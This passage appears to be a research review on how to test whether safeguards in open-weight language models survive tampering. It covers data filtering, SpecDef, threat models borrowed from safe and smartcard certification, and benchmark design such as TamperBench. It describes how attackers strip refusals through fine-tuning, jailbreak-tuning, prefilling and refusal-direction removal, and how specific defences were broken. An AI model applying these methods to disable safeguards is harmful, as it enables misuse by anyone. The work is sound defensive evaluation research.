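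A model receives each token as a list of numbers, so an attacker who can feed it any numbers can reproduce any prompt of the same length. A model that resisted all such attacks would therefore resist all those prompts. But Che and colleagues limited how much the numbers could change, and changed them only in one fixed passage of the prompt. This is a reasonable way to run an attack, but it leaves out most of the prompts that an unrestricted attacker could reproduce.

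When one family of attacks includes another, that relationship is more useful for refuting claims of resistance than for supporting them. One successful low-rank attack is enough to show that a model doesn't resist all fine-tuning. To use inclusion in a model's favour, a developer needs a reason to believe that whole families of attacks will fail.

### Knowledge that was never there

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, neither removing its refusals nor writing a clever prompt will help an attacker. Both attacks would fail because the model lacks the knowledge, so one result would be good evidence about the other.

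O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers and removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A weaker filter used a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. Each filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They trained the filtered models on 550 billion tokens and compared them with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text.

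Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the standard WMDP biology test, so the evaluators dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format, in which they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the choices side by side.

The absence of knowledge predicts a pattern across attacks. Those that add no information should fail, and those that supply the missing information may succeed. The results mostly fit:

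| Attack | Does it supply the knowledge? | Effect on the filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general text | No | None that the tests could detect |
| Automated prompt search | No | Little, especially in the second format |
| Changes to activations | No | Surprisingly effective in multiple choice, but not in the second format |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Yes, gradually | Slow recovery over as many as 10,000 steps |
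| A passage containing the answer | Yes | The models answered well |

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack on activations taught the model tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would explain why the attack failed in the second format. That's plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

The filtered models differ most clearly from earlier methods under fine-tuning on general text, which quickly undid circuit breaking (also called RR) but didn't change the filtered models' scores. A developer who knew why a model resisted one kind of attack could therefore have predicted its resistance to another, which correlations alone would not have justified.

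The prediction gives no reason to expect resistance once the attacker supplies the information. For the last row of the table, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from paper abstracts and gave the model the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract. But no model, including those with both defences, withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

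The safeguard also has to concern knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues looked at models that another team had trained on text with toxic and harmful content filtered out, and these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare facts, and a model can learn such behaviour from very little data, so filtering gives much less reason to expect resistance to fine-tuning that teaches it.

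### How hard is the knowledge to restore?

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 305 million tokens, which is more than earlier studies used but only about 0.06% of what the models had seen in training. They also averaged two full fine-tuning runs and two low-rank runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one. They acknowledge that someone who can manage 100 fine-tuning steps can probably manage thousands, and argue that the main obstacle may be getting good data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

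In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on a different kind of model, which learns from protein sequences and predicts missing parts of them. They left viral proteins out of the training data and later fine-tuned the models on the sequences they had removed. They put the cost of the computation at under 100 dollars for an attacker who already has suitable data.

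Filtering weakened the models on viral proteins, and it weakened larger models more. Fine-tuning then brought performance back to the level of an unfiltered model. This took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) for a model with 150 million parameters, and 14 to 24 for one with 3 billion. The larger job cost only 47 to 79 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues report side effects for only one model size, and these were small compared with the performance that fine-tuning restored.

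This attack requires the missing sequences, which are easy to get when they come from a public database. Dangerous laboratory know-how may be harder to collect. So, at least against attackers who can fine-tune, how well filtering protects a model depends on how hard the missing data is to get.

Some later work is more favourable to filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. *DETER* (2026), which uses filtering as the baseline for a different defence, reports that Rathi and Radford's method preserved more of the wanted knowledge and became more effective at larger scales. Maiwald and colleagues also cite Rathi and Radford as evidence that filtering takes far more computation to undo than methods applied after training.

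The most direct challenge comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that a lack of knowledge doesn't by itself make knowledge slow to learn. Take a tiny model that multiplies its input x by two weights:

> output = w₁ · w₂ · x

The attacker wants the output to equal x, where x is either 1 or −1. If w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about x. One gradient step of size 1 changes w₁ to 1, and the output then always equals x. If both weights are 0, the model behaves identically before the attack, but the gradient is 0, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

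Rescaling some of a large model's weights can also make fine-tuning faster or slower while leaving every output the same, because the changes cancel. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues in this way, then fine-tuned both for 293 steps on biology questions. The table gives averages over three seeds, with medians for the step counts.

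| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn fast | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's advantage on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model, which still had all its knowledge, look more resistant than the filtered one. Slow recovery is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is absent.

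Early in the paper, Rosati and colleagues call the filtered models' tamper resistance an artefact of how the weights happen to represent the model. Their results don't fully support this. On new questions, which are a better test of regained knowledge, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 percentage points behind the unfiltered one, though we can't tell from three noisy runs whether that gap is real. They also compared a filtered model they had sped up with an unfiltered one they had not. They argue that an attacker will use the fastest version available, so they should have tried to speed up both. Their attack was also much shorter than the original 10,000 steps. Later in the paper, they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget, and say that filtering can still be useful.

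Their argument doesn't affect the prediction about prompts, because rescaling doesn't change the model's outputs and so can't help an attacker who can only send prompts. If a model lacks the relevant knowledge, its resistance to one prompt attack is a good reason to expect resistance to another, provided that neither attack supplies the missing facts. The missing knowledge is a much weaker reason to expect fine-tuning to be slow.

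### Guarantees about training speed

A mathematical proof could in principle cover a whole family of attacks without testing them one by one. The work on filtering shows what such a proof can't rest on. If a guarantee depends only on what the released model knows, it has to give the same number for every rescaled version M′ that behaves identically, so

> guaranteed steps ≤ the smallest number of steps needed for any M′

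In the two-weight example, that number is one. A useful guarantee has to say something about the training process itself.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, try to provide this by controlling how fast a model can learn. In a simple model, the attacker's error is a valley that is very steep in one direction, with curvature L, and gentle in the direction the attacker needs, with curvature ℓ. A gradient step of size s multiplies the remaining distance in the gentle direction by 1 − sℓ. Once s exceeds 2/L, each step in the steep direction overshoots by more than the last, and training breaks down.

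The attacker therefore has to keep s small. At s = 1/L, each step covers only ℓ/L of the remaining distance. Halving that distance takes about 693 steps if L is 1,000 times ℓ, and about 693,000 if L is a million times ℓ. A developer who can raise L without changing the model's behaviour can make fine-tuning as slow as they like, at least for an attacker who trains the released model without first modifying it.

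Rosati and colleagues do this with a method called SpecDef, which greatly enlarges part of the effect of certain weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the change. They applied it to a Llama 3.1 model that had already gone through unlearning. With SpecDef at sufficient strength, training broke down at all five learning rates they tried, while scores on general tests changed by at most one percentage point. Ten earlier defences each failed at one or more of the same learning rates. The filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues lasted longest at the highest rate, about 126 steps compared with 20 to 66 for the others. Its base model was different, so the comparison is rough, but filtering still seems to have helped.

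Standard results about L give a number of steps that is enough in the worst case, but they don't prove that an attack with fewer steps will fail. The evidence that SpecDef stops ordinary training therefore comes partly from the experiments.

Rosati and colleagues also prove a result against their own method. Let M_max be the largest factor by which any weight matrix in the defended model can stretch its input. An attacker who understands the defence can lower it to

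> M_max^(1/k)

by making the model about k times larger. With k = 4, a factor of a billion becomes about 178. The developer can multiply the factor by a thousand at almost no cost, but the attacker needs only a modest increase in k to cancel it. On a model with 360 million parameters, restoring normal training required a model about 4 to 10 times larger, depending on the strength of the defence. At the strongest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Simpler means can undo SpecDef itself, as they acknowledge, but this result applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. They conclude that such methods can prevent accidents and put off attackers with few resources, but can't provide security against a capable one.

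SpecDef's threat model excludes people with the resources to train a model from scratch or to distil the released one by training a new model on its answers. The method also slows all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that is a main reason for releasing weights. Because SpecDef leaves the model's answers unchanged, a jailbreak prompt or prefilled reply that worked before the defence works just as well after it. In this case, even guaranteed resistance to fine-tuning would not predict resistance to input attacks.

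## What should the threat model state?

SpecDef slows every fine-tuning run but does nothing against jailbreak prompts, so whether it protects a model depends on the attacker. A threat model describes the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources, and defines what counts as a successful attack. If developers leave one of these out, readers have to guess, and many will guess in the defence's favour. Safe makers, cryptographers and smartcard certifiers have written such descriptions for decades, and their practice shows what each element is for.

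### What a TL-15 rating covers

The 15-minute TL-15 rating for safes, which Qi and colleagues use as a model, limits where testers attack, as well as their time and tools. Under the *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) from ULSE, the standards body of Underwriters Laboratories, testers attack only the door and front face of a TL-15 safe. A burglar who cuts through the back therefore hasn't refuted the rating. A maker who wants a rating for the whole body needs a different class, TL-15X6. Only one of the standard's ten classes includes explosives. The current edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), keeps the same front-face limit for TL-15.

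The available accounts of the test's details come from sellers. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers try to open the door or cut a hole of six square inches. Their drill bits can be at most half an inch wide, and only the time they spend using a tool counts. American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes* adds that testers study the safe's drawings beforehand and get about 20 minutes to plan. These few lines are enough for a buyer to tell which burglars the safe should stop.

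But the 15 minutes don't cover every way through the front. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a TL-15 safe may have a Group 2 combination lock. Matt Blaze explains in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004) that a practised person can often work out the combination of such a lock from its small mechanical imperfections, usually in 30 to 60 minutes and without leaving a trace. Locks have separate ratings for this reason. A strong door with a weak lock is much like a model that withstands fine-tuning but fails against a prefilled reply.

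The comparison with safes fails in two ways. Resisting attack for fifteen minutes is useful if an alarm brings somebody within that time, but nobody interrupts a person who is working on a downloaded model. Also, once one person has removed a model's safeguards, everybody can use that copy, whereas opening one safe doesn't open the others. Blaze observes that physical weaknesses rarely allow the cheap, low-risk attacks with easily replicated benefits that are common in computing. He also warns that a safe's rating isn't a true lower bound on the time needed to open it, because a better tool could appear after the test. Developers of open-weight models have the same problem, and their attackers' tools change much faster.

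### What the attacker wants and what counts as success

A developer who doesn't name the attacker's goal may protect the model against the wrong thing. TAR's second release was meant to withhold biological knowledge. Even before any attack, it complied with more harmful requests than the original model did, so readers would have been wrong to take "tamper-resistant" to mean "still refuses after tampering".

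The attacker's goal also determines how to measure harm. Suppose a model complies with 50 out of 1,000 harmful requests after an attack. If the 50 are scattered across many subjects, the attack has achieved little. If the 50 are every phishing request in the test, an attacker who wants to write phishing emails has everything they need. Average compliance is 5% in both cases, so the model would pass a 10% threshold either way.

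The threat model should specify the requests or questions, who or what judges the answers, and the reason for the threshold. A good reason refers to something outside the test, such as the score of an older model that experts consider harmless. Without one, a developer can set the threshold just above the defended model's score.

The capability constraint is meant to discount attacks that wreck the model, but a general exam also tests abilities that the attacker may not need. With a limit of 10%, the developer of CTRAP could report that the defence held on Zephyr, although the attacked model had become far more harmful. An attacker who wants abusive messages doesn't need the model to be good at physics. The limit should apply to the abilities that the attacker's goal requires, such as fluent writing for phishing or reasoning about biology for laboratory advice. Without any limit, a developer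 can dismiss a successful attack by pointing to some loss of ability, and a critic can claim success with a model that barely functions.

### Access, knowledge and time

Cryptographers build the attacker's powers into the definition of security. In the usual definition for encryption, an attacker submits two messages, receives an encrypted version of one of them and has to guess which one it is. The attacker's advantage is

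> advantage = |P(correct guess) − ½|

An encryption scheme is secure if no program limited to a given running time and number of requests has more than a negligible advantage. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can also have other messages encrypted. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, they can have other encrypted messages decrypted as well.

This extra power can change whether an encryption method is secure. Counter mode, a common method, combines each message bit by bit with a stream of random-looking bits. If the stream is good enough, counter mode withstands chosen-plaintext attacks. But an attacker who can request decryptions can flip one bit of the encrypted message and ask for the result to be decrypted, which the rules allow because the encrypted message has changed. Flipping the same bit in the decrypted text gives the original message, so the attacker always guesses correctly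 which message was encrypted. Calling counter mode "secure" therefore has no definite meaning unless we also state what the attacker can do.

An attacker's access to a language model can range from sending prompts to changing the weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do everything in that range. If a developer tests only fine-tuning and doesn't state what access the attacker has, readers may reasonably assume that "open-weight" covers the other attacks too.

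Cryptographic definitions specify an attacker's powers but not the methods, so they also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers can defend such broad claims by proving that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a problem that researchers have long failed to solve. No comparable proof exists for safeguards in downloadable weights, so developers have to list attack methods, as people who test physical safes do.

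Cryptography also relies on a secret key. OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, written for an open-source security firmware project, treats the source code as public but classes the signing keys as critical information. The developer of an open-weight model has no such key. They could keep the training method secret, but the attacker could still experiment on the weights indefinitely. If a claim depends on such secrecy, the threat model must state this, because the claim may fail once somebody works out or publishes the method. Otherwise, the threat model should assume that the attacker has read everything about the defence. This matters for SpecDef, because an attacker who knows how it works can restore normal training with modest effort.

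Timing covers both who moves first and how long the protection has to last. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, illustrates the second with two cards. An attack that takes a week is useless against a lost card if the operator deactivates its keys within days, but an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile if the card contains keys for the whole system. Where evaluators need a general cut-off, ENISA suggests three to five years, because the operator will normally have replaced that generation of cards by then.

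An open-weight model resembles the card with system-wide keys, except that nobody can replace it. Its protection stops mattering once attackers can get an equally capable model without safeguards, so the developer should estimate when that will happen. A budget in dollars also needs a date. If the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, an attack that costs 10,000 dollars today will cost about 3,600 dollars in three years.

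### Tools and budget

Qi and colleagues want threat models to state which tools are in scope, and evaluators to search that scope extensively. RepNoise's threat model allowed fine-tuning without stating a limit on the learning rate, so someone who read only the threat model wouldn't have known that high rates could break the defence. TAR didn't state whether its claim covered low-rank fine-tuning, which had already broken the defence.

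The threat model should also state whether the attacker can combine tools. Security Safe Store describes TL-15 protection as covering common hand tools "and any combination of these means". A similar phrase in SEAM's threat model would have made a large difference, because SEAM was much weaker against prefilling and direction removal together than against either alone.

The number of training steps is a poor measure of the budget by itself. Two of the original attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, but one used 32 passages per step and the other 64, so the second trained on twice as much text. A useful budget states the number of steps, the amount of text, the amount of compute, the number of attempts, the attacker's skill and the data they can get. A defence that fails one time in five can look perfect if the number of attempts is left out. Readers also need to know what data the attacker used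 to tell whether a filtered model withstood relevant text or only harmless text.

Smartcard certifiers score the attacker's effort in points, using a version of Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of products. Suppose an expert with specialised equipment finds an attack on a card in under a month. Under ENISA's rules, this scores 3 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, or 11 in total. If someone proficient then repeats the attack from a script within a day, using similar equipment, that adds 3, 2 and 4 points in the same categories, bringing the total to 20. If this is the easiest successful attack on the card, the card is rated "Basic", the lowest of four ratings.

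ENISA scores finding an attack separately from repeating it because users need to know what happens once somebody publishes the script. If the first attacker has extracted a master key shared by all the cards, repeating the attack generally adds no points. The attack in the example would then score only 11, which is too low for any rating. A stripped model is much like a master key, since anyone can use it without repeating the attack.

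The table extends the comparison to the number of points a downloadable model could receive. It uses the highest numerical scores for finding an attack and leaves out extra points for removing a chip's packaging.

| Factor | Highest score for a smartcard | Downloadable model with a published defence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 | 6 |
| Expertise | 7 | 7 |
| Inside knowledge | 9 | 0, because the weights and the method are public |
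| Number of samples | 3 | 0, because copies are free |
| Equipment | 7 | 7 |
| Special test samples | 9 | 0, because the attacker can already inspect everything |
| Total | 41 | 20 |

If repeating the attack adds no points, even the most demanding attack in the table would give the model only a "Basic" rating, unless the attack takes too long to be useful, in which case the model gets the highest rating directly. The points were set for cards, so the total of 20 has no official meaning for models. But the exercise does show that time, skill and equipment are the only obstacles left, and that only the first attacker faces them. ENISA concedes that rival criminals may not share their attacks, but with open weights, one person who publishes a copy without the safeguards for fun makes it available to everyone else.

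### Can authors choose an attacker they know they can beat?

Authors who know that prefilling breaks their defence can declare prefilling out of scope. Their paper may then contain a precise threat model, thorough tests and a true conclusion about a defence that protects nobody. Requiring clear threat models doesn't prevent this and may even make the result look more respectable.

In research on tamper resistance, the people who build a defence usually write its threat model too, so they can choose which attacks it covers. Safe and smartcard makers have less freedom to do this. A safe maker can't remove drills from the TL-15 test. For smartcards, ENISA provides a catalogue of attacks that evaluators have to consider at a minimum, and the laboratory chooses among them in agreement with the certification body. ENISA states that the catalogue is not exhaustive and encourages laboratories to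 look for new attacks.

The threat model should therefore give a reason for each exclusion, and readers can check that reason against what an attacker would do. An attacker who has a choice will take the cheapest route that works:

> cost to the attacker = min(cheapest successful attack in A, cheapest successful attack outside A)

Suppose that removing a refusal direction costs 5 dollars and fine-tuning costs 30. If a defence raises the cost of fine-tuning to 30,000 dollars but doesn't affect direction removal, the attacker still needs only 5 dollars. The claim about fine-tuning may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether this attacker can misuse the model. The comparison has to include skill and data as well as money, and the attack excluded from the threat model has to achieve the same goal as fine-tuning.

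Tamirisa and colleagues' exclusion of attackers with the resources to train their own model passes this test. RepNoise's exclusion of pruning is much harder to justify, since direct edits such as pruning usually take fewer resources than fine-tuning. INSEP excludes harmful fine-tuning, which takes more resources than the attacks INSEP covers. It could therefore increase the resources an attacker needs, but only up to the amount needed for a fine-tuning run.

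Brugere and colleagues justify excluding fine-tuning from INSEP's threat model by saying that fine-tuning has its own defences. That is a good reason if the developer releases the model with such a defence and has tested the two together. Otherwise, it only leaves the problem for somebody else to solve. A developer who believes that prompts don't work on the model should include them in the threat model and test that belief, rather than use it to justify excluding them.

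### The case for weaker attackers

A defence can be useful without resisting every attack. If developers required resistance to every attack, they would have to discard every current defence, including some that prevent real harm. Qi and colleagues, who broke two defences themselves, argue that protection under a weaker threat model is still progress, and give the example of a safeguard that survives fine-tuning on harmless data. They ask authors to state whether a defence is meant to withstand harmless changes, a limited set of attacks or attackers in general.

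The cost criterion doesn't apply to accidents, because nobody is looking for the cheapest way to cause one. Suppose that 10,000 firms fine-tune a model and 20% of them damage its refusals without noticing. A defence that reduces that share to 1% would prevent 1,900 unsafe deployments. It would be useful to the firms and their customers even if a determined attacker could still remove the refusals in an afternoon.

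Limited access can also justify a limited threat model. For example, a company can reasonably exclude pruning if customers can fine-tune its closed model only through its own service. But if the company also wants protection in case the weights are stolen, it has to assume an attacker with full access to them, and excluding pruning is no longer reasonable. Qi and colleagues point out that closed weights can leak, and that a durable safeguard would then serve as a second layer of protection.

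The value of a defence that only hinders careless or poorly equipped attackers is harder to judge. Such protection can be useful for safes. Blaze notes that some US government containers have a rating of zero minutes against forced entry, although breaking into one might take an hour in practice and attract a lot of attention. For secret papers, discovering a theft promptly can be almost as important as preventing it. A developer gets no such warning when somebody removes the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the delay ends for everyone once a stripped copy is online. Such a defence may still be worth having if it takes few resources and doesn't damage the model, but the threat model should name the attackers the defence is supposed to delay.

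### A complete example

Suppose a developer plans to release Alder-8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The developer removed text on dangerous biology from the model's training data. The model and all the figures below are invented.

| Element | Threat model for Alder-8B |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | To get dangerous biological knowledge that the attacker doesn't already have |
| Access | A full copy of the weights, so the attacker can change prompts, replies, activations and weights |
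| Knowledge | Everything about the filter, the training and the tests, but not the list of removed documents |
| Timing | The developer acts once, before release. The attacker has two years, after which the developer expects similar models without safeguards. The claim covers attack methods known at release. |
| Tools in scope | Full and low-rank fine-tuning on public text, including biology papers; direct weight edits; activation changes; prompts and prefilling; any combination of these |
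| Budget | Up to 20 fine-tuning runs, each with at most 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens; 5,000 dollars of computing at October 2026 prices; one experienced engineer |
| Harm and threshold | Accuracy on 1,000 unpublished multiple-choice questions, taking the attacker's best result. The attack succeeds at 40%, the score of an older model that experts consider harmless. Guessing gives 25%, and the same model trained on unfiltered data scores 65%. |
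| Capability constraint | The attacked model keeps at least 90% of Alder-8B's scores in general biology and writing. Before any attack, Alder-8B scores within two percentage points of the unfiltered model on both. |
| Excluded: training a new model | It costs far more than the budget and doesn't require Alder-8B |
| Excluded: a prompt or private data containing the answer | The attacker already has the knowledge |
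| Excluded: other harmful requests, such as phishing | The filter doesn't address them, and the developer makes no claim about them |

The exclusion of prompts containing the answer is the one to question, because pasting in a passage takes less effort than any fine-tuning run. It is justified only because the attacker's goal is to get knowledge they lack. But someone might already have a dangerous paper and need help understanding it, and a filtered model may well be able to help. If the developer is worried about that person, the attacker's goal has to include getting help with using dangerous knowledge, and the threat model has to allow prompts containing the answer.

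## How should a test be designed so that passing it means something?

The developer of the invented model Alder-8B could publish a full threat model, attack Alder-8B once with a badly tuned fine-tuning run, and truthfully report that the attack failed. That would be a false pass, meaning that the model passes the test but would fail against another attack that the claim covers. In the notation used earlier, a good test keeps P(pass F | not R) low. Each design choice in the table prevents a different kind of false pass.

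| Design choice | The false pass it prevents |
|---|---|
| Search over configurations | The attack failed only because of its settings |
| Several seeds | The attack failed only because of an unlucky run |
| Undefended reference | The attack would have failed against any model |
| Capability constraint | The model looks safe because the defence has ruined it |
| Harm plotted against budget | The test stopped just before the defence gave way |
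| Attack families held out of development | The developer fitted the defence to the attacks in the test |
| Adaptive attacks | The defence stops standard attacks in a way that an informed attacker can avoid |
| Outside testers | The people running the attacks had a reason to stop early |

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, has several of these features. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of a Llama 3 chat model with published defences. Two of its nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text, and three fine-tune it on harmful examples. Three more use "jailbreak-tuning", which attaches a jailbreak phrase to the harmful examples so that the model learns to comply when it sees the phrase. The ninth changes the prompt's embeddings without changing the model's weights. The StrongREJECT judge scores the replies from 0 to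 1.

### Searching for settings that work

For each model and fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings, such as the learning rate, number of steps and prompt format. A program chose each trial's settings based on earlier results. They discarded every trial that exceeded their 10% limit on lost exam accuracy and kept the most harmful of the rest.

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74 under this procedure, including all five with defences. The strongest attack was usually one of the three jailbreak-tuning attacks, so a developer who had tested only ordinary harmful fine-tuning would often have missed the worst result, even though jailbreak-tuning is also fine-tuning.

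Forty trials can still miss a weakness. If 5% of the possible settings defeat a model's safeguards, 40 random trials have an 87% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If only 1% do, the chance is 33%. A guided search should do better than a random one if partly successful settings help it find fully successful ones. However, this search optimised only for harmfulness and applied the capability limit afterwards, so it may have used many trials on settings that badly damaged the model's capabilities. An attacker who searched for settings that produced harmfulness and preserved capability might find a stronger attack.

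The embedding attack was run without a search for better settings, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. It did comparatively little harm to the larger models, but we can't tell from these results whether the models resist such attacks or the settings were poor.

How effective a defence looks also depends on whether a report gives the average or the worst case across the attacks tried. In an earlier version of the study, a defence called Triplet lowered the average harmfulness across malicious attacks by 0.25 but the worst-case figure by only 0.01. The average gives some idea of how much effort an attacker would waste on attacks that don't work, but once attackers know which attack works best, only the worst case matters.

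### Repeating the runs

A search normally runs each configuration once, so it has an 80% chance of discarding an attack that works one time in five. Running all 40 configurations with five seeds each would take 200 runs. A tester can use fewer runs by searching widely with one seed and then repeating the best few configurations with more seeds, including those that came close to succeeding.

Repeating the test also makes a model less likely to fail because of noise. Suppose 40 configurations all have a true harmfulness score of 0.50, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 40 measured scores will be about 0.61 on average, so picking it makes the model look worse than it is.

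Scores may vary between training runs because of measurement error, but also because one run really produces a more harmful model, which the attacker can keep. Evaluators can tell these causes apart by retesting the highest-scoring attacked model on new requests. If its score drops, the first result was partly due to the choice of requests or the judge's mistakes. If the score stays high, the attack succeeded, even if most other seeds fail.

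### Checking that the attack has teeth

Before crediting a defence with stopping an attack, evaluators need to check that the attack works on the same model without the defence.

Hossain and colleagues found that checking that an attack works on an undefended model isn't enough. They tuned defences on Qwen3-8B, an undefended chat model, running 30 search trials per defence to find settings that kept harmfulness low after a deliberately weakened attack. That attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to 0.56, and the best tuned defence reduced it to 0.07. Under a strong attack, however, no defence in the comparison brought the score below 0.82.

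The weak attack passed the reference check because it could harm an unprotected model. But it reached only 0.56, well short of what an attacker could achieve, and the defences had to stop only that weak attack. An evaluator should tune the attack on the undefended model until its results stop improving, then tune it again on the defended model, where the best settings may differ.

In a smaller example, TAR looked less effective in the final version of the TamperBench study, which used stronger attacks, than in the earlier one. It reduced worst-case harmfulness by 0.21 compared with the undefended Llama model in the earlier version, and by 0.12 in the final one. Jailbreak-tuning went from using about 100 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones to using 1,350 harmful examples alone, and ordinary harmful fine-tuning also got more data. Other details changed too, so the stronger attacks may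 not explain the whole difference.

A defended model also has to be compared with an undefended copy of the same model. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) compared three defended versions of Llama 3 with an undefended Llama 3.1, a later release. The best defended model, which used latent adversarial training (LAT), scored 0.321 on their scale of tamper resistance, and the undefended one scored 0.316. They conclude that LAT outperforms the baseline. But changing the number of examples per training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the difference between the two models, so the comparison doesn't show that LAT helped.

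Dombrowski and colleagues use the reference differently, to measure how much dangerous capability a model's safeguards hold back. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as the share of dangerous requests it complies with multiplied by its accuracy on WMDP. The "safety gap" is the difference in this figure between the released model and the same model with its safeguards removed. The gap grew with model size in both model families they tested, so a test on a small version of a model may understate the gap in the large one.

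### When the defence has damaged the model

The 10% limit screens out attacks that wreck the model. In one TamperBench run without this limit, harmful fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's exam accuracy by about 41 percentage points.

The limit compares the attacked model with the defended one, so it doesn't account for damage that the defence did before the attack. To measure that damage, evaluators also have to compare the defended model with the undefended one. TAR's 0.12 reduction looks much less attractive after this comparison. Its model got 18% of the exam questions right, while the models with the other published defences got at least 40%, and guessing would give about 10%.

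Hossain and colleagues investigated the TAR model's score of 18%. The scoring program had marked 22% of the model's replies wrong because they lacked the answer letter that the prompt required. When a language model graded the replies instead, the score rose to 24%, so most of the loss was not due to the format of the replies.

TAR still had an effect that the other four defences lacked. After malicious tampering, its model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model and 9% to 13% for the models with other defences. A model that had only become incompetent would give bad answers rather than refuse. The smallest Qwen model scored lower on harmfulness than the largest mainly because its answers were less specific and convincing, not because it refused more. Reporting refusals separately from answer quality shows whether a low harmfulness score comes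 from refusals or from poor answers.

The exam had only 140 questions, so the limit is rather unreliable. A model that scores 40% answers 56 questions correctly and can lose five before an attack is discarded. TAR's model gets about 25 right, so losing three is enough. A retrained model could easily gain or lose three correct answers by chance. Some effective attacks on TAR may have been discarded for this reason, in which case even the 0.12 overstates TAR's robustness.

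Evaluators should therefore use more questions and report results for several limits. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed their limit from 10% to 20% in the earlier version, harmfulness rose considerably for several models, including the one with Triplet. If such a change alters the conclusion, the threat model has to justify the choice of limit.

### Following the attack over time

TamperBench reports the best attack within a fixed budget. To find out how the result depends on the budget, evaluators can measure the model repeatedly during the attack, as in the study of 72 runs described earlier. The most useful curve for a worst-case claim is

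> H*(b) = the highest H(a(M)) over all tested attacks a that cost at most b and reduce capability by at most c

A reader concerned with a different attacker can find that attacker's budget on the curve instead of relying on the budget the evaluator chose.

Dahlgren and Muhamed also follow the attack over time, but reduce the result to one number. Let t be the number of fine-tuning steps so far and T the total. Safety(t) is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and Capability(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. They define

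> TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)
>
> TRI = the integral of TRS(t) from t = 0 to t = T

They call these the tamper resistance score and the tamper resistance integral. They measure both quantities every 100 steps, up to step 500, and estimate the area under the curve. The published values are all below 1, so they must be averages over the run (the area divided by T).

Multiplying the two quantities at each step is better than averaging them separately, because a model gets credit only for being safe and capable at the same time. The integral also distinguishes a defence that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 400, although both would look the same at step 500. Some models got worse and then partly recovered, and measuring only at the start and end would have missed part of this.

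But very different models can get nearly the same score. A capable model that has kept its dangerous knowledge, and answers 70% of the dangerous questions and 65% of the general ones correctly, scores 0.30 × 0.65, or about 0.20. A useless model that guesses at everything, with four options per question, scores 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19.

The integral also treats early and late failures as if they could cancel out:

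| | Safety, steps 0–250 | Safety, steps 250–500 | Capability throughout | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.315 |
| Model B | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.315 |

With 500 steps, an attacker gets all the dangerous knowledge from model A but only part of it from model B. With 200 steps, the attacker gets none of it from A but some from B. An average over steps would be the right summary if attackers stopped at a random step, but real attackers choose when to stop.

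TAR came last of the 11 models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, with a single score of 0.145 in their ranking and 0.161 in their text. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144. They conclude that TAR is safe at the expense of being useful, which readers couldn't have learned from the single score. But the separate figures also need careful reading, because a safety of 0.917 means that the model got about 8% of the biology questions right, when guessing would give 25%. A model that had only forgotten its biology would do no worse than guessing. Many replies probably contained no readable answer, and the scoring program counted them as wrong and therefore as safe.

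Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring the written reply and checking which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. But TAR's first release revealed more knowledge in full replies than in its choice of letters. Evaluators can use both methods and report whichever result shows more knowledge.

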